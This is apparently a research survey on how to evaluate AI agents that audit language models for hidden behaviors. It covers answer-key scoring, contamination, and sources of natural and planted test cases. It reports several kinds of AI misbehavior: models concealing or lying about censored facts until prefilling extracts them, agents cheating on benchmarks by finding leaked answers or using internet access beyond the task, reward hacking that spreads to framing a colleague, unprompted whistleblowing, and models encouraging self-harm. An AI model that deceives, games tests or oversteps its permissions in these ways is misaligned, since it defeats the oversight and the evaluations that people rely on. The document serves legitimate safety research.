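Reporting a behavior raises the agent's expected score only if *pk* is greater than 1/2. With a complete key, *k* is 1, so the agent should report anything that is more likely real than not. If the key contains four of every seven real behaviors, as in the example, the agent needs to be more than 87.5% sure. If the key contains fewer than half of the real behaviors, reporting loses points on average even when the agent is certain the behavior is real.

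In practice, *k* is high for behaviors that people have written about and close to zero for new ones. The agent would therefore learn to report well-known behaviors and leave out new ones. Removing the penalty would instead let the agent add guesses without lowering its score, as AuditBench's scoring rule does up to its limit of ten.

Checking unlisted reports avoids both problems. To make this possible, the agent could supply prompts that bring out the behavior, and the grader could run them many times on the target and a comparison model. Someone would still have to decide how large or frequent an effect must be to count.

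### Estimating how many behaviors are missing

Two audits of the same model can give a rough estimate of how many behaviors neither has found. Suppose auditor A finds 12 real behaviors and auditor B finds 10, with 6 in common. B found half of A's behaviors. If B's search was independent of A's, B probably found about half of all the behaviors, so the total is about

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different behaviors, which leaves about 4 unfound. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

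Independence means that B is no more likely to find a behavior A found than any other. Shared reading breaks this condition. Suppose 4 of the 6 common findings came from an article that both auditors had read. Without those 4, A found 8 behaviors and B found 6, with 2 in common, which suggests a total of 8 × 6 / 2 = 24. Adding the 4 from the article gives 28, so about 12 behaviors remain undiscovered instead of 4. The article increased the overlap between the auditors' findings, so the original calculation overstated how thorough their search was.

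AI agents are especially likely to have read the same things, since developers train them on much of the same text. Differences in difficulty also make the estimate too low, because both auditors will find the obvious behaviors and miss the well-hidden ones. The estimate will be too high if the auditors divide the work, for example by having one test in English and the other in Chinese, because they will have fewer findings in common. False reports also inflate it, since two auditors seldom make the same mistake.

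### A blinded audit with planted flaws

In November 2026, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested an auditing agent on targets much simpler than language models. They trained eight statistical models to predict death, or death or disability, within six months of a stroke. They then made three flawed copies of each, every copy with one planted error:

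- the predicted risk was too low for a particular group of patients;
- the effect of a known risk factor was reversed;
- the risk jumped suddenly at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. It had access only to their predictions and wasn't told that anyone had planted flaws, although its instructions listed the three kinds of problem to report. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs (96%) on models that had one, and listed it first in 68 of those 69. A script the researchers wrote to detect these kinds of flaw found all 24.

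For each flawed model, either all three runs found the flaw or none did, so the 72 runs amount to 24 independent results. All three runs on one model missed the same reversed risk factor, so comparing repeated runs of one agent would have given no hint that anything was missing.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, bringing the total that the researchers could check to 1,089. They tested each report on the model itself, using rules they had fixed in advance. For example, a reported jump had to change the predicted log-odds by at least 0.25, which multiplies the odds by about 1.28. Liu and Yang expected at most 10% of the reports to fail, but 60% did.

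They then looked at the 655 failures more closely. In 412 of them, the model did what the report described, but the effect was below the threshold. Another 79 held for at least 5% of patients, and the researchers could not find the remaining 164 in the model at all. The agent's precision therefore depends heavily on what the key counts as correct:

| What counts as correct | Share of checkable reports |
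|---|---|
| The planted flaw only, at one report per successful run | About 6% |
| Anything that passed the check fixed in advance | 40% |
| Anything found in the model, including small or local effects | 85% |

The 6% figure understates the agent's performance because it counts every real problem that nobody planted as a mistake. The 85% figure is generous because it includes effects too small to matter to a doctor and uses categories the researchers chose after seeing the results.

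The eight original models were "clean" only in that nobody had added a flaw. In 21 of 24 runs on them, the agent listed at least one problem. Some of these models naturally make predictions in small steps, so many such reports were accurate. But in 11 runs, the researchers could not find the problem the agent listed first. When a model has no planted flaw, a high position on the list is therefore poor evidence that a problem is real.

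A clinical model returns an exact number for any patient, so a program can test a report directly. Language models would be harder to check this way because their answers vary and another model usually has to judge them.

### Errors in planted keys

An answer key can be wrong even about a behavior that testers tried to plant. Before using models from AuditBench, Kane and colleagues checked 13 of the smaller ones, which are based on Qwen3-14B. Under criteria registered in advance, a model passed if it showed its intended behavior in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and if that rate was clearly more than 20 percentage points above ordinary Qwen3-14B's. Only 7 passed. The failures included the models trained to flatter users, to promote themselves and to favor Russian interests.

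Training may still have affected the other six. A model could fail because its behavior was weak, or because ordinary Qwen3-14B also behaves that way, which is plausible for flattery. The result doesn't apply to AuditBench's larger Llama models, which its developers checked separately. But an agent that examined the flattery model and reported nothing unusual would score zero, even if the model hardly differed from the original.

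Testers should therefore measure the behavior in each model before they grade anyone on finding it. If a model doesn't show a behavior that was planted in it, they can train it again until it does, but if the behavior was supposed to occur naturally, they have to correct the answer key or drop the case.

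## Does the auditing agent discover the behavior or remember it?

An auditing agent that reports political censorship in Qwen3 may have discovered it by questioning the model or known about it before the audit. The report gets full credit under the answer key either way. In experiments on related tasks, agents have known about published findings without showing any sign of it in their reports. Researchers looked for censored facts that the target model knew but their agent did not, and found only one.

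### How the answer reaches the agent

An agent can most directly learn about a documented behavior from its training data, which includes papers, blog posts and news articles about other models. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed how hard this is to notice in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on a language model to work out what its individual components do, and compared its explanations with those in published studies. One study examined how GPT-2 works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. When the researchers asked Claude about that study without letting it run experiments, it gave the exact positions of the components in the network and described what each one does.

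Claude did not mention during its analysis that it recognized the task. Most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, and they still contained mistakes. An agent can therefore write a report that is original in wording and partly wrong even though it already knew the answer. On other tasks, Claude showed no sign of recalling the study but could guess a mechanism close to the published one.

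An agent with web access can also look the answer up. Scale AI's *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) tested search agents on three common benchmarks. For about 3% of questions, the agents found a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face that included the answers. Blocking that site lowered their accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%.

The leak can be much larger for older tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied six medical benchmarks. Their main agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which exam-preparation sites have copied widely. For the newer MedXpertQA, the figure was below 1%. They estimate that leaks raised overall scores by at most 4%. Natural cases are probably more exposed than these figures suggest, because an agent that knows the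 target model's name can search for articles about it instead of finding one exam question among thousands.

An agent without web access can still find answers in its own working environment. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in 2025 that agents had found the solution to a hacking challenge accidentally left in a configuration file. In an audit, a model's file name can also reveal the behavior. One model built to assume its user is a woman has a name ending in "user-female".

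Finally, the agent may recognize the target from its writing and then recall what it has read about that model. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify which of eight models, each from a different family, had written a single response. Their classifier was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. It was still right 55.9% of the time after another model had paraphrased the text and the researchers had removed its formatting, punctuation and capital letters. Related models were harder to tell apart. Between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, the classifier was right 61.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

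A language model that has not been trained for the task does much worse. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models asked to judge which of two named models had written some code were right at most 82% of the time, on a pair that code length alone could separate with 89% accuracy. On two other pairs, every judge did worse than chance because it could tell the styles apart but attached the wrong names. Recognition by style is therefore a real risk for an agent that can train or run a classifier, and a smaller one for an agent that only reads the replies.

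### Why publication spoils a natural case

A published description of an open-weight model's behavior remains correct, but any agent trained after publication may have seen it, and the tester cannot replace the behavior with a different natural one. Publication can also weaken tests on later models from the same company, since an agent trained on reports of censorship in Qwen3 will suspect it in Qwen3's successors.

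AuditBench's 14 planted behaviors are public and will become contaminated in the same way, but a tester can use the same training methods to plant a new one that nobody has described. An agent that has read about AuditBench would still know what kinds of behavior testers like to plant, and it might also know that models trained on synthetic documents tend to leak them. The tester therefore has to vary the method as well as the behavior, so that the agent can't exploit what it knows.

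### The search for a fact the agent did not know

In *The CCP accidentally made great model organisms*, Tran, Jakkli and colleagues tried to build a natural test that an agent could not pass from memory. They did the work in a MATS research sprint in the winter of 2025–26. "CCP" stands for Chinese Communist Party.

The investigation began with Jakkli, who knew nothing about Falun Gong and tried to learn about it only by questioning a Qwen3 model. The model invented examples of members convicted of fraud and violence, promised not to lie, and then blamed the movement for the harm its members had suffered. He concluded that Falun Gong was a small organization that had caused unnecessary violence, and that claims of persecution were exaggerated. In fact, the movement had tens of millions of followers at its peak.

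Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already knew about Falun Gong, got much further with Qwen3-32B. Qwen returned nothing when asked directly about allegations of forced organ harvesting. Claude then tried an academic framing, a prefilled answer, and finally a question about medical ethics, which led Qwen to describe a 2019 tribunal's findings on the subject. An investigator who knows the answer can recognize that a reply is incomplete and keep going. The comparison was not controlled, because the two investigators questioned different models and Claude could use prefilling.

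Tran and colleagues therefore looked for facts that met three conditions:

- the target model knows the fact;
- the target conceals it;
- the investigating model does not know it.

The third condition ruled out the famous cases, including the Tiananmen Square protests and the imprisonment of Liu Xiaobo, because Western models' training data covers them. Events from early 2025 were too recent. For example, Claude and GPT-5 had been trained too early to have information about Thailand's deportation of 40 Uyghur men to China in February, but as of October 2025 the researchers could not confirm that any Chinese model had it either.

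On November 11, 2024, Fan Weiqiu, 62, drove an SUV into a crowd at a sports center in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, killing 35 people. A court sentenced him to death on December 27, and the authorities executed him on January 20, 2025. The training data of Kimi K2 0905, a version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, included these events, while the training data of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-5 did not.

It took the researchers some effort to establish that Kimi knew the fact. Kimi first denied that there had been an attack, then placed the attack in October and added a slashing that never happened. In a fresh conversation, it gave mostly accurate details but said that no official information existed about what had happened to Fan. Even when Tran said he thought Fan had been executed, Kimi would not confirm it. The researchers gave up and assumed that Kimi did not know.

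An agent running on GPT-5-codex later discovered that Kimi knew what happened to Fan after the attack. In a replication with Claude Sonnet 4, the agent prefilled the start of a sentence about Fan's fate, and Kimi completed it with the death sentence and the correct execution date. The researchers had earlier mistaken Kimi's concealment for ignorance. A tester who asks ordinary questions may make the same mistake and discard a good test case for lack of evidence that the target knows the answer.

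Prefilling can also produce false confirmation. Later in the replication, the agent prefilled a list of facts that already included the execution date. Kimi repeated the date but wrongly added that the court had pronounced the sentence the same day. The target's completion is evidence of its knowledge only for facts the agent did not supply.

### The tasks and their scores

The researchers originally wanted the agent to discover the attack, then the attacker, then his execution. This proved too difficult in one investigation, so they split it into two tasks. They compared these with three others:

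| Task | Target | Does the target lie? | Did the agent know the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most recent incident in Zhuhai that would embarrass China | Kimi K2 | Yes | No |
| Given that a car attack took place there, find the attacker and his fate | Kimi K2 | Yes | No |
| Find out what happened to Falun Gong | Qwen3-32B | Yes | Yes |
| Extract sentences from *Harry Potter* | GPT-OSS-20B | No, it refuses | Yes |
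| Find a planted assumption that the user is female | A fine-tuned Gemma 2 model | No | Described both ways |

The researchers list the task in the last entry among those whose answer the agent knows, but elsewhere they say the agent does not know the answer. The second description makes more sense, because the agent had to uncover the assumption by testing the model.

In both Zhuhai tasks, the instructions said that a Chinese company had trained the target to be sensitive about embarrassing information and that the target might lie. The agent therefore did not have to discover that Kimi was censored. The first task gave equal credit for the date, the nature of the attack, the location, the casualties and the attacker. The second gave half of the credit for the attacker's sentence and execution.

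A judge model gave each investigation two scores. The correctness score, which ran from −10 to +10, rewarded correct claims and penalized incorrect ones. The other, which the researchers call a Bayesian score, measured whether the evidence the agent gathered supported its conclusion. An agent would lose points for reporting an admission the target never made, treating one weak signal as proof, or ignoring strong evidence against its conclusion. A careful investigation could get a good Bayesian score even if it reached the wrong answer.

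The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, did five black-box runs. Its conclusions about Falun Gong were mostly correct, but three runs had low evidence scores, which the researchers attribute to the agent relying on what it already knew. If scored only for correctness, these runs would have looked like successful investigations.

The agent did worse on the Zhuhai tasks. The open-ended task was the hardest. The task that started from the car attack was easier, and the agent's evidence scores on it were fairly high. White-box tools for reading activations and word probabilities did not improve results on these tasks, though the researchers consider this test preliminary.

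Five runs are too few to establish how often an agent relies on memory. If three of the five show a problem, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The Falun Gong and Zhuhai cases also differ in target and kind of fact, so prior knowledge may not explain all of the contrast between them. The low Zhuhai scores came from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which dates from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current agents could extract. Current agents would be hard to test on the same tasks because their training data probably includes descriptions of the attack and may include the researchers' own account.

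### Measuring what the agent can answer without the target

A no-access baseline measures how well the agent does when it cannot investigate. The tester gives the agent the same instructions and answer format but no access to the target, then scores its guesses as usual.

Suppose an agent scores 70% with the target and 55% without it. Only 15 percentage points came from investigating. Another way to express this is to ask how often the investigation solved a case that the agent would otherwise have got wrong. If *A* is the score with access, *B* is the score without it, and investigating never spoils a correct guess, this share is

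(*A* − *B*) / (1 − *B*) = 0.15 / 0.45 = 1/3

The agent solved a third of the cases it could not guess, which is much less impressive than 70%. The estimate is also noisy, because with 100 separate runs in each condition, the margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 13 points.

Measuring how agents score without tools can change which one looks better. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested search agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that are supposed to require long web searches, and counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. With search, MiniMax M2.5 scored 73.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 69.8%. But MiniMax solved 44.5% without any tools, while DeepSeek solved only 20.4%, so search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek.

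The assumption that investigating never spoils a correct guess can be badly wrong. In another experiment, the researchers let six models search a collection of documents stripped of everything that supported the right answer. The models solved 6.2% of the questions on average, compared with 26.1% without search. Fruitless searching apparently led them to abandon answers they already had. A target that lies could have the same effect on an auditor, so a small gap between *A* and *B* may hide successful investigations offset by correct guesses that the agent abandoned. Comparing the two conditions case by case would reveal this.

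The Zhuhai tasks need a baseline too, even though the agent did not know about the attack. An agent told that someone had carried out a car attack in China could guess that a court had sentenced the attacker to death. If the judge gave partial credit for naming the death sentence without the right dates, the agent could earn points without learning anything from Kimi.

For a famous behavior, a tester could replace the target with a similar model that lacks it. For example, if the agent still reports censorship after questioning an uncensored model, it is reporting what it expected to find. This test also catches an agent that asks the right questions but ignores the replies.

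Prior knowledge is a legitimate source of hypotheses, so a high baseline does not mean that the agent did anything wrong. A good human auditor would also check a Chinese model for censorship early on, because others have found it in similar models. But a test full of familiar behaviors gives little information about whether the agent would find an unfamiliar one, and an agent trained on such a test may learn to recall instead of investigate.

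### Keeping the answer away from the agent

Choosing a target or a fact newer than the agent works well until agents are trained on more recent data. *LiveBrowseComp* introduced 335 questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Without tools, every model tested solved fewer than 2% of them. Facts that a model conceals are harder to replace with newer ones, because the target must have learned them. Tran and colleagues note that Kimi seems to have seen relatively little text from after June 2024, so it may or may not know about any particular later event.

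This remedy also works better for older agents, but developers mostly want to test their newest agent, which was usually trained on more recent text than the available targets. For a behavior, unlike a historical fact, the date that matters is when someone first described it. An agent trained before anyone reported Kimi K3's habit of mentioning a nonexistent grader could not recall the report, but it could easily guess that a new Qwen model is censored.

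Removing web access only stops the agent from looking up the behavior online. The tester has to remove the target's access as well, since a target that can search might pass the results to the agent. Tran and colleagues switched it off for both. The restriction also has to be complete. In one coding test, CAISI allowed agents internet access so they could install software, and in two cases OpenAI's o3 used it to find a later version of the code it was supposed to fix. An auditing environment should have the weights and tools installed in advance, and someone should check its files for clues. CAISI found few successful cheats on most of its benchmarks but many more attempts, so reading the transcripts is worthwhile even when scores look normal.

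Hiding the target's identity is easy and clearly useful. Seer's *Hidden Preference Investigation*, part of the software Tran and colleagues built for their agents, replaces the name of the "user-female" model with "model_0". But an alias stops helping once the agent works out which model it has. Asking a chat model who made it often reveals the maker, and an agent with white-box access can compare the number of layers and the vocabulary with those of public models. The behavior itself may also identify the target. If a question about Tiananmen produces a reminder to observe the relevant laws, the agent can fill in much of the rest from memory. Testers could ask the agent after each audit which model it thinks it examined, then compare scores from the runs where it guessed correctly with scores from the rest.

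Unpublished cases offer the best protection against an agent remembering a behavior or finding it through search. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes an automated system that finds unexpected behaviors in models and edits the prompt to test what causes them. A tester could keep findings like these private and ask an agent to predict how a particular edit changes the target's behavior. Even an agent that had read a general description of the behavior might not know the effect of that edit.

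An auditing agent can guess a behavior even if it has never been published. In CAISI's hacking tests, every model tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves a challenge has been solved, and none succeeded, because the strings are arbitrary. A behavior such as flattering users is much easier to guess, so a private case still needs a no-access baseline. The case also stops being private once the researchers who found it publish it, as they usually want to do.

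### Scoring the evidence as well as the answer

Even when the agent already knows the answer, a tester can check whether its investigation alone would have justified the conclusion. Tran and colleagues do this with an evidence score, which works best for catching careless use of memory, such as attributing to the target a statement it never made.

It is weaker against an agent that knows the answer and uses it to choose its questions. Such an agent can ask about the right event, get the target to confirm it, and present a transcript that supports its conclusion, but it might never have found this evidence without knowing where to look. The judge model may have read about the behavior as well. GPT-5, which graded the explanations for Haklay and colleagues, also showed signs of remembering the GPT-2 study, and a judge that knows the answer may accept weak evidence for it.

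One improvement is to record where each piece of information first appeared. *LiveBrowseComp* did this for web searches and found that more than half of each model's queries were based on something the model had thought of itself, not something it had retrieved. In an audit, a grader could give full credit for a fact only if the target mentioned it before the agent did. An honest agent would lose some credit for good guesses that it went on to confirm, so this is better as a separate score than as a replacement for correctness.

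Another is to corrupt the evidence and see whether the conclusion changes. Haklay and colleagues mixed their agent's experimental results with randomly shuffled versions of the same results:

(1 − *α*) × original + *α* × shuffled

The agent saw the true results when *α* was 0 and only shuffled results when *α* was 1. Its accuracy fell substantially once *α* exceeded 0.7, so it relied considerably on the experiments even though it could recite the published answer. Smaller amounts of noise had little effect, either because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because the true pattern was still visible.

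A tester could adapt this to conversation by replacing some of the target's replies with those of a model that lacks the behavior. Such checks matter less for the 90-question test by Casademunt and colleagues, because its questions are fixed and it scores only the target's answers. Nobody has yet published a corruption test of an agent auditing a natural case.

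## How much can so few natural cases show, and where could more come from?

The natural cases documented so far could expose a large weakness in an auditing agent, but they are too few to measure its success rate precisely. Public sources describe about ten distinct behaviors, and finding the same behavior in several models adds little evidence. Automated searches of released models have recently found many more, although each search mostly finds the kinds of behavior its designers built it to look for.

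### Counting behaviors instead of models

If an agent succeeds on eight of ten unrelated cases, its observed success rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94% (using Wilson's method, which suits small samples). The agent's true failure rate could therefore be almost half.

Related cases provide even less information. Casademunt and colleagues studied censorship in Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax models, which is close to studying one behavior three times. The three developers work under the same Chinese rules, the researchers asked all the models the same questions, and plain-text completion worked well on all three families. An agent that discovers the censorship in Qwen will probably discover it in DeepSeek too, so the second success adds little information.

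A standard formula converts related cases into an equivalent number of independent ones. If *n* cases come in groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between an agent's results on two cases from the same group, then

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is 0, every case counts in full, and when *r* is 1, each group counts as a single case. With *r* = 0.8, the three censored families count as 3 / 2.6, or about 1.15 cases.

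Planted suites have the same problem. AuditBench has 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviors, so with *r* = 0.8 they count as 56 / 3.4, or about 16, independent models. The table compares AuditBench with a hypothetical natural set of four behaviors, each found in three models. It assumes the agent succeeds on 75% of the models in each set.

| Test set | Models | Effective number | 95% interval, counting models | 95% interval, using the effective number |
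|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | 56 | 16.5 | 62% to 84% | 51% to 90% |
| Four natural behaviors | 12 | 4.6 | 47% to 91% | 32% to 95% |

The value of 0.8 is an assumption, and with *r* = 0.5 AuditBench would count as about 22 cases. Results from Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that detection depends heavily on the behavior. Using ordinary chat, their agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. Detection also varied widely with the training method, and this variation lowers the correlation within each group.

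Testers can enlarge a planted suite, but they gain little unless they add new behaviors. Planting the same 14 behaviors in eight models each would raise the effective number only from 16.5 to 17.0, while planting 14 new behaviors in four models each would double it to 33. Extra versions of a behavior are still useful for comparing training methods.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends estimating the effect of grouping from the scores themselves instead of guessing *r*. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the margin of error tripled once he allowed for grouping, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, which is more like one behavior in several models, the margin nearly doubled. This calculation is unreliable with only a few groups,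 so a tester with four natural behaviors would still have to assume a value for *r*.

Running the agent more often doesn't add cases either. AuditBench's 16 runs per model average out the variation between runs on that model, but not the variation that comes from which behaviors the testers chose. Miller gives an example in which the chance of success varies evenly from 0% to 100%. Repeated runs can then remove at most two-thirds of the variance in the average score, and by his formula 16 runs already remove 62.5%.

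### What a small set can still show

A small set of natural cases can reveal a large drop in performance. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of planted cases and the tester suspects its true success rate on natural ones is 50%. The tester needs about 16 independent natural cases for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If each behavior appears in three models and *r* is 0.8, the tester needs about 42 models covering 14 behaviors, which is more behaviors than anyone has documented well. Fewer cases can be informative if the agent fails them all. If it fails ten out of ten independent cases, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 0% to 28%.

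Comparing two agents is also easier than measuring one. Miller recommends giving both the same cases and analyzing the difference in their scores on each case, because much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out. If the agents' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference.

These calculations treat the cases as a random sample from a larger population of behaviors, but people documented the existing ones because they were conspicuous, politically sensitive or easy to measure. The confidence intervals don't include uncertainty about how the agent would do on other kinds of behavior, and adding more cases of the same kinds would not fix this.

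### Searching for prompts that trigger a behavior

Most automated searches start with a description of a behavior and look for prompts that produce it. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Johnson and colleagues (2025) trained investigator models to do this. Given a randomly chosen target behavior, the investigator writes a varied set of prompts meant to produce it.

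Rare behaviors are hard to search for this way because an investigator that almost never succeeds gets little feedback to learn from. In June 2025, the nonprofit research group Transluce addressed this by estimating a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's answers fit a written description, and using the estimate to guide agents trained by reinforcement learning. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* profile of Transluce, the agents searched Llama, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 models and found, among other things, that ordinary-seeming prompts could lead models to encourage self-harm.

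Transluce's later catalog is the largest public source of unplanted behaviors. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), in *WeirdChat*, report more than 1,300 patterns of behavior in six recent open-weight models, with over 175,000 annotated transcripts. They worked in four steps:

1. They searched for single prompts that trigger a behavior. One method used the model's internals to evolve prompts toward the behavior, and another generated and tested prompts in bulk.
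2. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, decided whether each response showed the behavior by working through a list of yes-or-no questions.
3. A person reviewed what the search had found. When the person and the judge disagreed, another model revised the questions, and they repeated this until the labels consistently matched.
4. They grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many more responses to estimate how often each behavior occurs.

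The third step was necessary because a search for outputs that satisfy a judge also finds outputs that the judge misclassifies. For example, an early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful.

The confirmed behaviors range from trivial to dangerous. Some appear in 1% of responses and others consistently. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told a user with high medical bills that suicide was the loving choice. Chowdhury and colleagues do not know what causes either example, so an answer key could include the prompt and the rate but not the cause.

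The catalog provides far fewer than 1,300 independent cases, but it still adds a lot. It covers six models and five broad categories of harm or error. If each of the 30 model-category combinations is a group of about 43 patterns, the effective number of independent cases is about 59 when the correlation within groups (*r*) is 0.5, and about 137 when it is 0.2. These values of *r* are guesses, but both results are well above ten.

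Many of the patterns would make poor targets for an open-ended audit because they depend on a particular kind of prompt. An agent that never asks DeepSeek-V4-Flash about moral dilemmas has little chance of seeing the switch to Russian. A tester could instead give the agent the triggering prompt and ask which part causes the behavior. Anyone can then check the answer by editing the prompt. Gemma 4 31B was both the judge and one of the six targets, so a different judge should recheck at least the Gemma entries.

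### Exploring with Petri and measuring with Bloom

Petri, the automated auditor that Soligo and colleagues used on Gemma, can explore more broadly because it holds long conversations and simulates tools. A researcher writes seed instructions that describe a situation, an auditor model acts it out with the target, and a judge scores the transcript on many qualities. For Petri's first release, Anthropic ran it on 14 models with 111 seeds.

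Several models tried to report wrongdoing at fictional companies without being asked. Anthropic had already seen this in its own models, but tests with Petri showed it was more widespread. The researchers confirmed what drives the behavior by changing one feature of the scenario at a time. Models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, when the company's leaders were not involved, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. Some still tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. Closed models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 had the highest rates, so for anyone who wants permanent targets, this is mainly a lead to follow up in open-weight models.

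Petri's average scores are a poor basis for an answer key. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which raised the number of seeds to 181, explains that the scores depend on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could bring out each behavior. Adding more seeds that prompt deception, for example, would raise a model's deception score. Comparisons between models on the same seeds are more meaningful.

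Bloom, a related tool, measures how often a model shows a behavior that a researcher specifies. It writes many scenarios around the behavior, runs them with the target model and scores each one. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) hand-labeled 40 transcripts and found that their best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. They also tested Bloom on ten quirks, each planted by instructing a Claude model to behave oddly. Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten.

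The tenth quirk was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one, so Bloom had measured a natural behavior in the model they meant to use as a control. Anthropic has since integrated Bloom into Petri, which makes it easier to measure a behavior after discovering it.

### Looking for changes in the weights

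Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, searched for behaviors without describing them in advance. They compared the weights of a chat model with those of its base model:

Δ*W* = *W*(chat) − *W*(base)

Singular value decomposition breaks this change into directions and ranks them by how strongly they can affect the output. Zhong and Raghunathan took the top 20 directions from each of two weight matrices in every layer. They then ran the model on a million conversations and, for each direction, collected the ten whose activations pointed most strongly along it and the ten whose activations pointed most strongly the opposite way. GPT-5.1 summarized in at most ten words what those conversations had in common.

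They applied this to OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, but only one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. To check whether this reflected a real habit, the researchers wrote 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen did use the most emoji, but the number of directions predicted the rate poorly, since OLMo had fewer directions than Llama and used emoji far more often.

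All three models also had directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. About 0.1% of the examples in a sample of OLMo's public training data concerned Midjourney. This confirms that the method picked up something in the training, but a tester would still have to show that the models write or respond to such prompts differently from other models before adding this behavior to an answer key.

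The method can also fail to find a direction for a topic that is in the training data. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the sampled OLMo examples, but no direction's summary mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that those examples may not have changed the model's behavior much.

### Why a search finds some behaviors more than others

Each of these tools is limited by its inputs and its judge. Chowdhury and colleagues searched for behaviors that appear after a single prompt, so they would have missed Gemma's growing distress over several turns. They would also have missed behaviors that models show only as agents with tools, such as the code sabotage that *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes. Zhong and Raghunathan's method cannot reveal a response to a secret phrase unless that phrase appears in the conversations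 they run through the model.

Sheshadri and colleagues could measure this bias because they knew which behaviors they had planted. They ran Petri, with 106 of its default seeds, on each AuditBench model and gave their agent summaries of the 50 most notable transcripts. With the summaries, the agent found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Many of the seeds concern opportunities for serious sabotage, and agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents that didn't. Half of the agents with summaries asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, that the other agents almost never raised.

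Results also depend on which model runs the search. Gupta and colleagues had different models play out the same Bloom scenarios with an ordinary model and with one that had a planted tendency to become more and more enthusiastic. The two models' scores differed by about 1 point on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 ran the scenarios, and by about 6 points when the other models did.

Natural cases collected with Petri are ones that this kind of search can find, so a tester who uses them to evaluate an agent built on Petri will overestimate the agent. It would be better to collect cases with several methods and report the agent's success separately for each.

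### Behaviors that training did not demonstrate

Testers can also create cases between planted and natural by training a model in a plausible way and seeing what behaviors develop. Anthropic did this in 2025 with reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of solving it. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. Outsiders could not study those models because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights.

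In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the work with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. They gave each model programming problems with three exploitable flaws and rewarded it for passing the tests. In some runs, the prompt described the flaws but told the model not to use them. In others, the researchers first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the flaws.

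All the models learned to cheat under most settings when the prompt described the flaws. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The wider misbehavior was much less consistent. In the documents-only runs, two copies of Olmo 7B with different random seeds scored 12.8% and 10.0% on the overall measure of misalignment, while two copies of Olmo 32B scored 6.3% and 5.7%. Most of the increase came from one test in which the model could frame a colleague, which the two Olmo 7B copies did in 65% and 39% of attempts.

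Golechha and colleagues also trained models on the same tasks with the flaws removed, to separate the effect of cheating from that of reinforcement learning in general. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its control. The evidence for Olmo 7B is weaker because its control also drifted toward misalignment. The synthetic documents also made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning.

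| | Planted | In between | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the behavior? | The testers | The testers chose the training but not everything that resulted | The developer, or nobody |
| What is known about the cause? | The exact training data | The training setup, with a control run | Usually only what outsiders can infer |
| When can testers write the answer key? | Before training, then check it | After measuring the trained model | After outsiders measure the model |
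| Can testers make more? | Yes | Yes, but some runs produce no clear behavior | No, they can only find more |

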